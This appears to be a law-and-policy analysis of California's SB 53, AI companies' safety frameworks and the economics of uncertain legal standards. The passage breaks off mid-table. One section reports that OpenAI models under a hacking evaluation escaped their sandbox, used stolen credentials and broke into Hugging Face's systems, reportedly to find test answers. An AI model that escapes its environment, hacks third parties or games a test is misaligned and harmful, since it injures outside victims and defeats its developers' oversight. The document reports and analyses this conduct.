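It isn't clear how a court would resolve an ambiguity in OpenAI's safety framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state, but they often read an ambiguous law that imposes penalties in favor of the defendant, which would favor OpenAI. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute, but the state probably has the better argument. The main reason to read a penal law narrowly is that people deserve fair notice of what it prohibits, and a company would struggle to argue that it lacked notice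 of a promise it wrote itself.

OpenAI could also say it had made an honest mistake. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about complying with a framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover the failure to comply, so if OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, it might have a defense for telling the public it had complied, but not for leaving out a safeguard the framework required.

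In its accusation, the Midas Project assumes that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has that role, but OpenAI (2026) published it only on May 28 and didn't specify which document had served since January. This probably wouldn't clear the company, because if the Preparedness Framework didn't count and OpenAI had published nothing else for the purpose, it would have spent almost five months without a framework, which is also a violation.

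### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

A company has a reason to promise less once the state can enforce its promises. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares this framework with Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, which takes a position in this debate, but anyone can check the differences between OpenAI's two documents.

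| Subject | Earlier policy | Document for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: wide internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability | Safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards that reduce risk to acceptable levels |
| OpenAI: a model at the highest cybersecurity level | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model while its risk exceeds acceptable levels |
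| OpenAI: outside evaluation | The company "will" work with outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and they are available | The company "may" seek outside experts' input |
| Anthropic: a model that reaches a dangerous capability | Apply the specified safeguard or pause | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |

In the second row, both OpenAI documents describe the highest level in almost identical words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. They differ only in what happens when a model reaches that level. A company that has promised not to deploy such a model can still argue that it may continue training it.

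OpenAI's new framework may be thinner simply because it also serves as the public summary of a fuller document that the company keeps under the EU's code of practice. But SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish the framework itself, so readers would expect a document written for California to contain the important commitments.

The fines probably don't explain the weaker wording. Suppose halting development for a month would cost a company $200 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about the fine would break its promise and pay. Companies have more to fear from the publicity of a state lawsuit, and from negligence plaintiffs who could show a jury the broken promise.

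Competition is the main rival explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the policy's core commitment to pause. By then, the company had a separate document for SB 53, so fear of enforcement doesn't easily explain the change. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think the company had given in to that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead."

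OpenAI also made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors before SB 53 became law. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the release, publicly announce the change, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

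Competition therefore seems to better explain why Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy, and enforceability seems to better explain why both companies wrote a separate legal document. A company worried only about competitors would have had no reason to keep its stronger promises in one document and put weaker ones in another. However, this inference is based on only two companies, and both pressures could have influenced the same decision.

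A company's voluntary promises can still create legal liability when they are in a separate document. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. If a company told the public that it would halt development at a certain point while secretly planning to continue, the attorney general would have a plausible case.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained a vague promise to run new evaluations if an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had carried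 out additional ones. The improvement looks "material" on any ordinary reading. But Google may have kept its promise if it did the additional evaluations before the launch, because the clause as Gallagher quotes it doesn't require the company to publish them.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a precise promise. In August 2025, xAI set a rule that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit wasn't meant for coding models. xAI was easier to embarrass than Google because its promise was clearer, which gives other companies a reason to avoid numbers even where no law applies.

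KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. These companies have very different reputations for caution, so the change is at least as consistent with competition as with fear of a California lawsuit.

### When courts accept procedures as compliance

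The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in employment law, where companies' own procedures gradually became the measure of whether they had obeyed a vague statute. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964 without defining it. Personnel managers and lawyers began recommending visible procedures, such as written policies and internal grievance offices, to protect against lawsuits, although courts hadn't yet agreed that these procedures offered any protection. The procedures spread until they seemed like something any responsible employer would have. Employers' lawyers then pointed to them in court as evidence of compliance, and judges began to accept them. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity," in which organizations help create the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

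Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who only mentioned an employer's procedures from those who treated them as relevant and those who deferred to them. Deferring meant inferring from a procedure's existence that the employer had treated people fairly, without asking whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over time and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, and when the legal theory required the judge to assess something about the organization that nobody could observe directly.

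The Supreme Court made procedures part of the legal test in 1998. An employer can avoid liability for some harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. Employers usually show that care by pointing to a complaint procedure.

The rise in deference doesn't prove that the procedures were ineffective. Employers may have improved them over those decades, and the opinions leave out disputes that settled. Some procedures do work. In a study of 708 workplaces, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for the results did much more. A judge who asks only whether an employer has a program can't tell whether the program is a kind that works.

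In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice," and it made the practice compulsory in the same bill. A similar process took decades in employment law. SB 53 is better than the pattern Edelman described in one respect, because a company has to follow its framework, whereas an employer could benefit from a grievance office that accomplished nothing.

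But a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework can also tell a jury that it obeyed California's safety law. It is hard to observe how dangerous a model was before it hurt anybody, so a judge may be tempted to look at the developer's committees and documents instead. Edelman's evidence suggests that judges are most likely to defer to companies in cases like this. Plaintiffs would need to show what the framework left out, not only whether the company followed it.

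### Employers that judged their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, covering an employer only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt, and applicants have no way to check.

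For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers, or under 5 percent. Thirteen had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs weren't covered. An employer whose audit showed a large gap between groups also had a reason not to publish it, since it could help somebody sue for discrimination.

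Weak enforcement made the problem worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one violation among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

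The definition only partly explains the low number of audits, since a stricter regulator would have found more violations under the same wording. But the definition and lax enforcement reinforced each other, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score and so have little basis for a complaint.

Companies have a harder time exempting themselves under SB 53 because it determines coverage by computing power and revenue. OpenAI still made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, concluding that a condition for its duty was not met based on evidence that outsiders could only partly examine.

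### An escape outside the reporting duty

A definition can also be too exact. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

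SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and the law defines four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Whether the July escape fits |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that leads to death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No, because no known harm came close |
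| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, for lack of an injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The escape was the kind of conduct the legislature had in mind, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But if such a model causes $900 million in damage and injures nobody, the developer may not have to tell the state.

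The fourth kind is the only one that might apply, because it requires no injury. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and had told the models not to leave the test environment or attack another company, so the exclusion may not apply.

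OpenAI has a better argument in the word "deceptive." Exploiting a security flaw isn't necessarily deception. Using stolen credentials, as the models also did, is more like deception, but they used them against Hugging Face, and the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer." The case for a report would be much stronger if the models turned out to have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitoring. On the facts OpenAI disclosed in July, the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside it.

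The state might still have learned of the incident from the regular summaries that large developers send it, or from an employee, since SB 53 protects certain staff who report a serious danger to the public. Officials can also write to the company, as several states did in an August letter criticizing OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). But they could do so only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

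### The promise to halt

The escape also revived the argument over OpenAI's own commitments. In its Preparedness Framework, the company had promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought the escaped models had reached that level. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but thought the point could be disputed. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this case were severe enough. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, but people can disagree about what counts as new.

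Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models in the July incident, High in cybersecurity, and the escaped models had reportedly operated on their own for days. So OpenAI's reading of its clause would seem to require the safeguards too. The company didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

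By July, though, the Frontier Governance Framework had become OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, and it contains neither the clause on misalignment nor the promise to halt. A violation of the Preparedness Framework in July would therefore be harder to prove illegal than one in February.

OpenAI did act on the voluntary promise the following month. It announced that, based on preliminary tests, it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the July incident. It paused some internal work on the model while strengthening security. The pause counts against the view that only enforceable promises matter, although it came a few weeks after a very public failure, and it is unclear whether pausing "some" work amounts to halting development.

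### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

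The request may have been self-interested. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find it harder to bear the burden of monitoring systems and compliance staff. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, as most of SB 53's main duties do. OpenAI also had reason to do what it was asking the state to require after July regardless of the law, and a legal requirement would make its competitors pay to do the same.

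The proposal addresses the right gap, because it concerns what a model does before anyone gets hurt. But "monitoring" is another undefined term. It covers both a company that checks its records once a week and one that can stop a test within seconds. If the legislature let each developer describe its approach in its framework, the strength of the duty would again depend on the company's wording.

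Legislators could make the reporting duty clearer by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system, whatever the damage. Courts already have experience with the idea of unauthorized access from computer crime law. The victim can also often detect the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, so the state wouldn't have to rely entirely on the developer to learn of it.

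## How uncertainty about a duty changes the care a developer takes

A developer that doesn't know what reasonable care requires may do more than it thinks necessary, in case a court turns out to be strict, or it may do less, in the hope that the court will be lenient. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that either response can be rational, even if courts are right on average. The choice depends on how wide the uncertainty is and what the developer would have to pay.

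### Two opposing effects

In the original model, a company chooses how much risk to create, like a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. To make the reasoning easier to follow, suppose instead that a developer chooses how much to spend on precautions. Let x be that spending and L(x) the expected harm to other people, which is the chance of an accident times its size. More spending reduces the harm, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. Society does best when x + L(x) is as small as possible.

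The law requires spending of at least z, but the developer learns z only when a court decides the case. If it spent enough, it pays nothing, and if it spent too little, it pays for all the harm. A developer that cares only about its average costs therefore minimizes

x + Pr(z > x) × L(x)

where Pr(z > x) is the chance that the court requires more than the developer spent.

That chance affects care in two ways. Because the developer might escape liability, preventing a dollar of harm saves it less than a dollar on average, so it has less reason to be careful. But extra spending also makes liability itself less likely, which can save the developer from paying for any of the harm. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, call the saving from a smaller harm the "injury effect" and the saving from a smaller chance of liability the "liability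 effect." If x* is the best level of spending for society, their result is that the developer spends more than x* when

q(x*) × L(x*) > 1 − Pr(z > x*)

Here q(x*) is how much one more dollar of care reduces the chance of liability, so the left side is the liability effect. The right side is the chance of escaping liability. It is also the part of a dollar of harm that the developer ignores, because at x* the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of harm.

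### A worked example

The figures in this invented example are in millions of dollars. The last three columns give the developer's own expected cost, which is its spending plus the damages it expects to pay. In the fifth column, the standard is 20, 30 or 40, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 percent. In the sixth, it is 0 or 60 with equal chances. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

| Spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost: standard known to be 30 | Developer's cost: standard 20, 30 or 40 | Developer's cost: standard 0 or 60 |
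|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 72.5 | **55** |
| 30 | 52 | **82** | **30** | 43 | 56 |
| 40 | 44 | 84 | 40 | **40** | 62 |
| 50 | 42 | 92 | 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Society does best when the developer spends 30, because spending another 10 would prevent only 8 of harm. If the developer knows that the standard is 30, it spends exactly that. If it spent 20, it would have to pay for all 70 of the remaining harm, and spending more than 30 would bring it no benefit.

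If the standard could be 20, 30 or 40, the developer spends 40. Going from 30 to 40 costs it 10 but cuts its expected damages from 13 to zero. Of that saving, 2 comes from the smaller harm and 11 from removing the chance of liability. Society gains only the 8 of harm prevented, which is less than the 10 spent, so the developer is taking too much care.

If the standard is equally likely to be 0 or 60, the developer spends 20 on care. It would need to spend 60 to be safe from liability. Any smaller amount leaves a 50 percent chance of liability, so extra spending below 60 reduces its expected liability by only half of the harm prevented. Raising spending from 20 to 30, for example, prevents 18 of harm but saves the developer only 9, which is less than the extra 10 it spends.

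Both uncertain standards average 30, so courts can be right on average and still lead a developer to take the wrong amount of care. Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that a little uncertainty around the right standard leads to too much care and a lot leads to too little. Making a law clearer can therefore raise spending and then lower it. In the example, guidance that narrowed the range from 0 or 60 to between 20 and 40 would double the developer's spending, and a ruling that settled on 30 would then reduce it by a quarter.

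Calfee and Craswell add that a company is more likely to overcomply if a lot of expected harm remains even at the best level of care, because escaping liability is then worth more. A company that dislikes risk is also more likely to overcomply.

### When the developer can't pay

These results assume that the developer could pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose it could pay only a fifth before running out of money, which makes avoiding liability worth less to it. With a known standard of 30, it still spends 30, because spending 20 would add expected damages of 14, for a total cost of 34. But if the standard could be 20, 30 or 40, it spends only 20. Its expected total cost is 30.5 if it spends 20, 32.6 if it spends 30, and 40 if it spends 40.

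A known standard therefore works better than an uncertain one when the developer has limited assets, because the developer can avoid all liability by spending a definite amount. But if the developer could pay only a tenth of the harm, it would choose to do nothing, because its expected damages would be 20 and precautions would cost 30.

Moderately limited assets can improve the outcome. A developer that could pay for only half of the harm would spend 30 in the middle case, which is the right amount, because its smaller liability offsets its incentive to overcomply.

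### How the penalty changes the result

The next table shows what the developer spends under different penalties, again in millions of dollars. The fines apply whenever the developer falls short of the standard, whether or not anybody is hurt.

| What the developer pays if it falls short | Standard known to be 30 | Standard 20, 30 or 40 | Standard 0 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 30 | 40 | 20 |
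| Half the harm | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A fifth of the harm | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the harm that the required care would have prevented | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A fixed fine of 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| A fixed fine of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule in the fourth row, the developer no longer overcomplies. If it spent 30 and the court required 40, it owes only the 8 of harm that the extra care would have prevented, instead of the full 52. A 25 percent chance of paying 8 isn't worth spending another 10 to avoid. Calfee and Craswell prove that uncertainty can only reduce care under this rule, because the penalty for falling slightly short is close to zero. But a court can apply the rule only if it can tell which injuries better precautions would have prevented.

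Economists traditionally recommend offsetting a low chance of punishment with a larger penalty, so an offender with a one in four chance of paying would owe four times the harm. This works if damages cover only the preventable harm. For example, doubling them when the standard is 0 or 60 raises spending to 30. But if the developer pays for all the harm and already overcomplies, reducing the damages may be the right correction. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) similarly recommends the usual multiplier when it is uncertain whether anyone will detect a violation, but not when it is uncertain what the law means.

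Under a fixed fine, developers tend either to meet the strictest standard that might apply or to take no precautions. If the standard could be 20, 30 or 40, the developer spends nothing when the fine is below 40 and spends 40 when it is above. To get any precautions, the fine must be just over 30 when the standard is known to be 30, and over 120 when it could be 0 or 60. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would have no effect in any of these cases.

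Cure periods, like the one in Colorado's new law, give a company time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. They remove the reason to overcomply, since the company can wait until the state tells it what the law requires. In the example, a developer with a guaranteed cure period would spend nothing until it received notice and then spend whatever the state asked for, 30 on average. Waiting does little damage if the violation is a badly written explanation of a hiring decision, because the company can write a better one. But a cure period would be a poor way to enforce a duty to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't undo an attack that has already happened.

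### Enforcement aimed at the worst offenders

So far, the chance of a penalty has depended only on whether the developer fell short, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers often pursue the worst offenders first. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, model this by assuming that enforcement is more likely the further a company falls below the standard. They find that more uncertainty about the law then always makes the company worse off, even if the average standard stays the same. The company looks like a worse offender if the regulator is stricter than expected, but gets no reward for having done more than it had to if the regulator is more lenient.

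Penalties that grow with the shortfall have the same effect. Suppose the developer in the example pays $2 million for every $1 million it falls short. If it knows the standard is $30 million, it spends that amount and pays no penalty. If the standard could be $20 million, $30 million or $40 million, it still spends $30 million, but a 25 percent chance that the standard is $40 million exposes it to a $20 million penalty and raises its expected cost to $35 million. It would pay up to $5 million to have the law clarified, although its precautions wouldn't change.

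This could explain why large companies that can easily bear a loss still ask for clearer laws. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. But answering the survey did not commit them to paying those taxes. Some companies have reason to prefer a vague law. For example, a developer that could pay only a fifth of the harm would have an expected cost of 30 under the known standard and 20 if the standard could be 0 or 60.

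The result reverses, and uncertainty benefits the company, if the company needs permission before it acts and a cautious regulator approves only plans that comfortably exceed the requirement. An extremely strict reading is no worse for the company than a fairly strict one, since the regulator refuses either way, but a very lenient reading makes approval more likely. A law that let the government block the release of AI models could work like this. The analysis measures what companies gain or lose, so it doesn't show whether the public would be safer.

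### How uncertainty could help

Some economists argue that uncertainty can make a crude law work better. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, considers a regulator that can't observe how much each company would gain from a harmful action. The main example is a European exemption for agreements such as exclusive dealing. The exemption applies if the companies involved have market shares below 30 percent, but they can't be sure how the European Commission will measure their shares.

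Suppose one company has a share of 25 percent and little to gain from an agreement, while another has 35 percent and a lot to gain. If the Commission measured shares perfectly, the first would go ahead and the second wouldn't. If it might misjudge either share, the first may decide the agreement isn't worth the risk, and the second may decide it is. Both changes can benefit society if the regulator has put the threshold in the right place, because companies near it cause similar amounts of harm but gain very different amounts. In a numerical example that counts companies' gains as fully as the harm to others, uncertainty raises welfare by 30 to 77 percent.

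Lang finds that the benefit holds only if the uncertainty isn't too large, and doesn't recommend making laws ambiguous on purpose. The argument also treats a company's profit as a benefit to society, which is doubtful when AI developers are racing each other. If developers gain mainly by releasing a model a month before their rivals, those with the most market share at stake would go ahead despite a vague law, and much of their gain would come from competitors.

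A different argument applies when companies have different costs of care. A company that can take precautions cheaply should take more of them, but a single known standard gives it no reason to exceed that standard. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows that uncertainty about the standard can help, because each company weighs the cost of a little more care against a gradual fall in its chance of liability. In the paper's example, every company whose costs are up to four times the average does exactly what a known standard requires. Under moderate uncertainty, companies with lower costs take more care, and most companies come close to the level that would be best for them.

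Suppose the earlier example also includes a second developer that can take the same precautions at half the cost. Its best level of precaution is the one that costs the first developer 40. If they know the standard is 30, both meet it and go no further, and the total cost to society is 149. If the standard could be 20, 30 or 40, both go up to 40, which is right for the second developer but too much for the first. The total cost falls to 148, so in this example the benefit of the second developer's extra care only just exceeds the waste from the first's.

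In one simulation by Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, the total cost of accidents first rises as uncertainty increases, then falls well below its starting point, and finally rises again when the law becomes too vague to have much effect. A legislature would have to choose the right amount of vagueness, which nobody knows how to measure.

They also describe a second way that uncertainty can help. If reasonable care means what is best for the average company, and a company doesn't know the average cost of care, it will guess partly from its own cost. A company with cheap precautions will expect a strict standard and take more precautions. But they acknowledge that this can go wrong if companies confuse what is legal with what suits them. A developer used to taking large risks might also conclude that large risks are normal. With only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could examine each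 one's costs, so there is less need for vague rules to get more care from those with low costs.

### The value of waiting

In practice, a developer can wait to see what the law will require before choosing its precautions, an option the basic model leaves out. Suppose a state will soon require one of two incompatible monitoring systems, each equally likely and costing $30 million. A developer that builds one now has a 50 percent chance of having to build the other too, so its average cost is $45 million. Waiting keeps the cost at $30 million. The developer will wait unless having a system in the meantime would save it at least $15 million.

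Now suppose that either system would prevent $40 million of harm while the state decides, but the developer expects to pay for only $10 million of that harm. The developer waits, although society would be $25 million better off if it built one of the systems now. This problem comes from the prospect of a clearer rule later, so more careful courts wouldn't solve it. US developers have a similar reason to delay anything that only a state law requires, since Congress may override that law.

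*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to businesses adopting AI, finds that uncertainty can also justify small early investments. A company facing an irreversible expense and an uncertain payoff should generally want more than a small expected profit before committing, but a pilot project may be worth paying for if it improves the later decision. An AI developer could, for example, start recording what its models do in a format that either monitoring system could use.

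Delaying precautions is much less dangerous if the developer also delays the model's release. If it releases the model before taking precautions, the public bears the risk while the company can still choose which precautions to take. A law can prevent this by banning release until the precautions are in place, but a vague requirement could then delay a safe model too.

### Minimum requirements and the supply chain

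A legislature can combine an uncertain duty with a fixed minimum. Kolstad and colleagues find that this helps if the uncertain duty alone would produce too little care, and makes things worse if it already produces too much. They would generally set the minimum below the best level of care, because courts won't accept less than the minimum but may demand more, so companies also come to expect a stricter court. In an extreme example, the standard could be either 0 or 60, and the state imposes a minimum of 10. The developer would conclude that the court must require 60, and would spend twice the right amount.

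A clear minimum can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Either company can make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and have the same costs. On the scale used here, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety without the law, for a total of 0.5. The law then requires the specialist alone to make sure the product reaches 0.49. The developer can now add nothing, because it knows the specialist has to reach that level anyway. The specialist does so, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's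 falls almost to zero.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement has this effect however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. But requirements on both can make everyone better off. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. They wouldn't reach that outcome without the law, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had done its part.

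The backfiring effect doesn't appear in a later model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). This model adds several competing specialists, a more detailed account of how they negotiate fees with the developer, and costs based on how AI errors fall as training data grows. Minimum safety levels then raise investment wherever they apply, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Without regulation, the developer may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. The backfiring result therefore seems to depend on how the companies bargain and compete. The later model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is more useful for problems such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot.

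### Whether the assumptions fit frontier AI

Limited assets matter most for the largest harms. A leading developer could probably pay for $1 billion of damage, but not for a pandemic. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $100 billion in assets. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, which is 1 percent of its assets. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the danger, even if it knew a court would hold it fully liable.

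The developer also has to know L(x), the harm it can expect at each level of care. If it believes the harm is only a fifth of the true figure, it behaves like a developer that can pay for only a fifth of the harm. It spends 30 if the law clearly requires 30, but only 20 if the law could require 20, 30 or 40. A clear requirement is therefore especially valuable when developers underestimate a danger, provided that whoever wrote the requirement didn't make the same mistake. The company that most underestimates a risk is the most likely to go ahead, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that overconfidence is common in young industries with many start-ups.

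Courts don't know how much harm to expect either. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe that a court applying the Hand formula might require almost nothing or a very expensive precaution. The example in which the standard is 0 or 60, and the developer takes too little care, is therefore a better guide to catastrophic risks. For familiar harms from chatbots, the range of standards a court is likely to set is narrower, and the developer can usually pay the damages. It may then overcomply, for example by using a filter that blocks many harmless conversations.

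Competition makes precautions more expensive for the developer than for society. Suppose that every dollar spent on testing delays the model enough for the developer to lose a dollar of profit to a rival. If the standard could be 20, 30 or 40, the developer spends 30 instead of the 40 it would spend without competition, so the race happens to cancel out its overcompliance. But if the developer could also pay damages for only a fifth of the harm, it would spend nothing even under a known standard of 30. Meeting that standard would cost it 60 (30 on testing and 30 in lost profit), while doing nothing would cost 40 in expected damages. A clear rule that binds every competitor would reduce this problem because they would all face the same delay, whereas under a vague duty the developer that chooses the most lenient reading gets to market first.

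Reputation can instead lead a developer to spend more on care, because customers may leave after an accident whatever a court decides. If this cost the developer a further fifth of the harm, its spending when the standard is 0 or 60 would rise from 20 to 30. But Trout argues that market pressure is much weaker when an accident doesn't involve a company's product failing its customers. A model that helps a stranger attack a power grid may still work well for paying customers. An AI disaster comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and each developer has little reason to consider its rivals' losses.

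Finally, in the model, all the money a developer spends on care reduces harm, but a developer can also spend money on lawyers and documents that make it look careful. In the example with a standard of 20, 30 or 40, suppose the developer has spent 30 on precautions and could spend another 10 on paperwork that would persuade any court it had been careful enough. The paperwork would save it 13 in expected damages but leave the harm at 52. Fear of liability can also keep a company from learning from its accidents. Trout and colleagues point to evidence from cyber insurance that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them to prove negligence.

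## What has been measured about firms facing unclear laws

In theory, a slightly unclear duty makes companies take too much care, and a very unclear one makes them take too little. This is difficult to measure in real companies because a new law usually changes several things at once. Suppose a state with no AI law starts to require "adequate testing" and hires 20 investigators, and investment in its AI companies then falls by 20 percent. Investors may have left because nobody knew what "adequate" meant, because they expected testing to be expensive however "adequate" was defined, or because they worried about the investigators. A law with an exact list of tests might have reduced investment just as much.

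The theory is about precautions, so a clean test would measure how they change when a duty becomes clearer but stays equally strict and equally well enforced. Most studies of real companies instead count investments, products or months of delay. If a law reduces the number of products, companies may have given up on dangerous ones, useful ones or both.

### Medical devices before and after guidance

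The best evidence from real companies concerns medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest ones, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, before anyone can sell them, and it assigns each kind a product code. The economist Ariel Stern compared the first device approved under each code with the next one submitted after that approval. Using approvals from 1977 to 2007, she found that the first device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer under review.

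Stern estimated that the delay cost a company at least $6.7 million, or about 7 percent of the cost of developing a high-risk device. Companies short of money tended to let others go first. Among makers of heart devices, they made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers, depending on how she defined a shortage of money.

The FDA might take longer to review the first device of its kind because it doesn't understand the technology, or because nobody has decided what an application must prove. Defibrillators help separate these explanations. The FDA approved the first implantable one in 1984, and from 1997 it gave some new designs their own product codes. By then it knew how defibrillators worked, yet the first device under each new code still took longer than later ones.

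Stern ran a wider test of whether unfamiliar technology caused the delay, using 183 heart devices sorted by function into eight groups. Being first under a product code added five to seven months, while being first in a whole group added no detectable delay. She concluded that unfamiliar technology wasn't the main cause. But eight groups are too few to settle the point, and her margin of error for being first in a group runs from a year faster to ten months slower.

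The FDA later published guidance on how it would evaluate four kinds of heart device. It had already approved several devices of each kind, so applicants mainly learned what to submit.

| Device | Applications studied | Average months to approval before guidance | Average months to approval after guidance |
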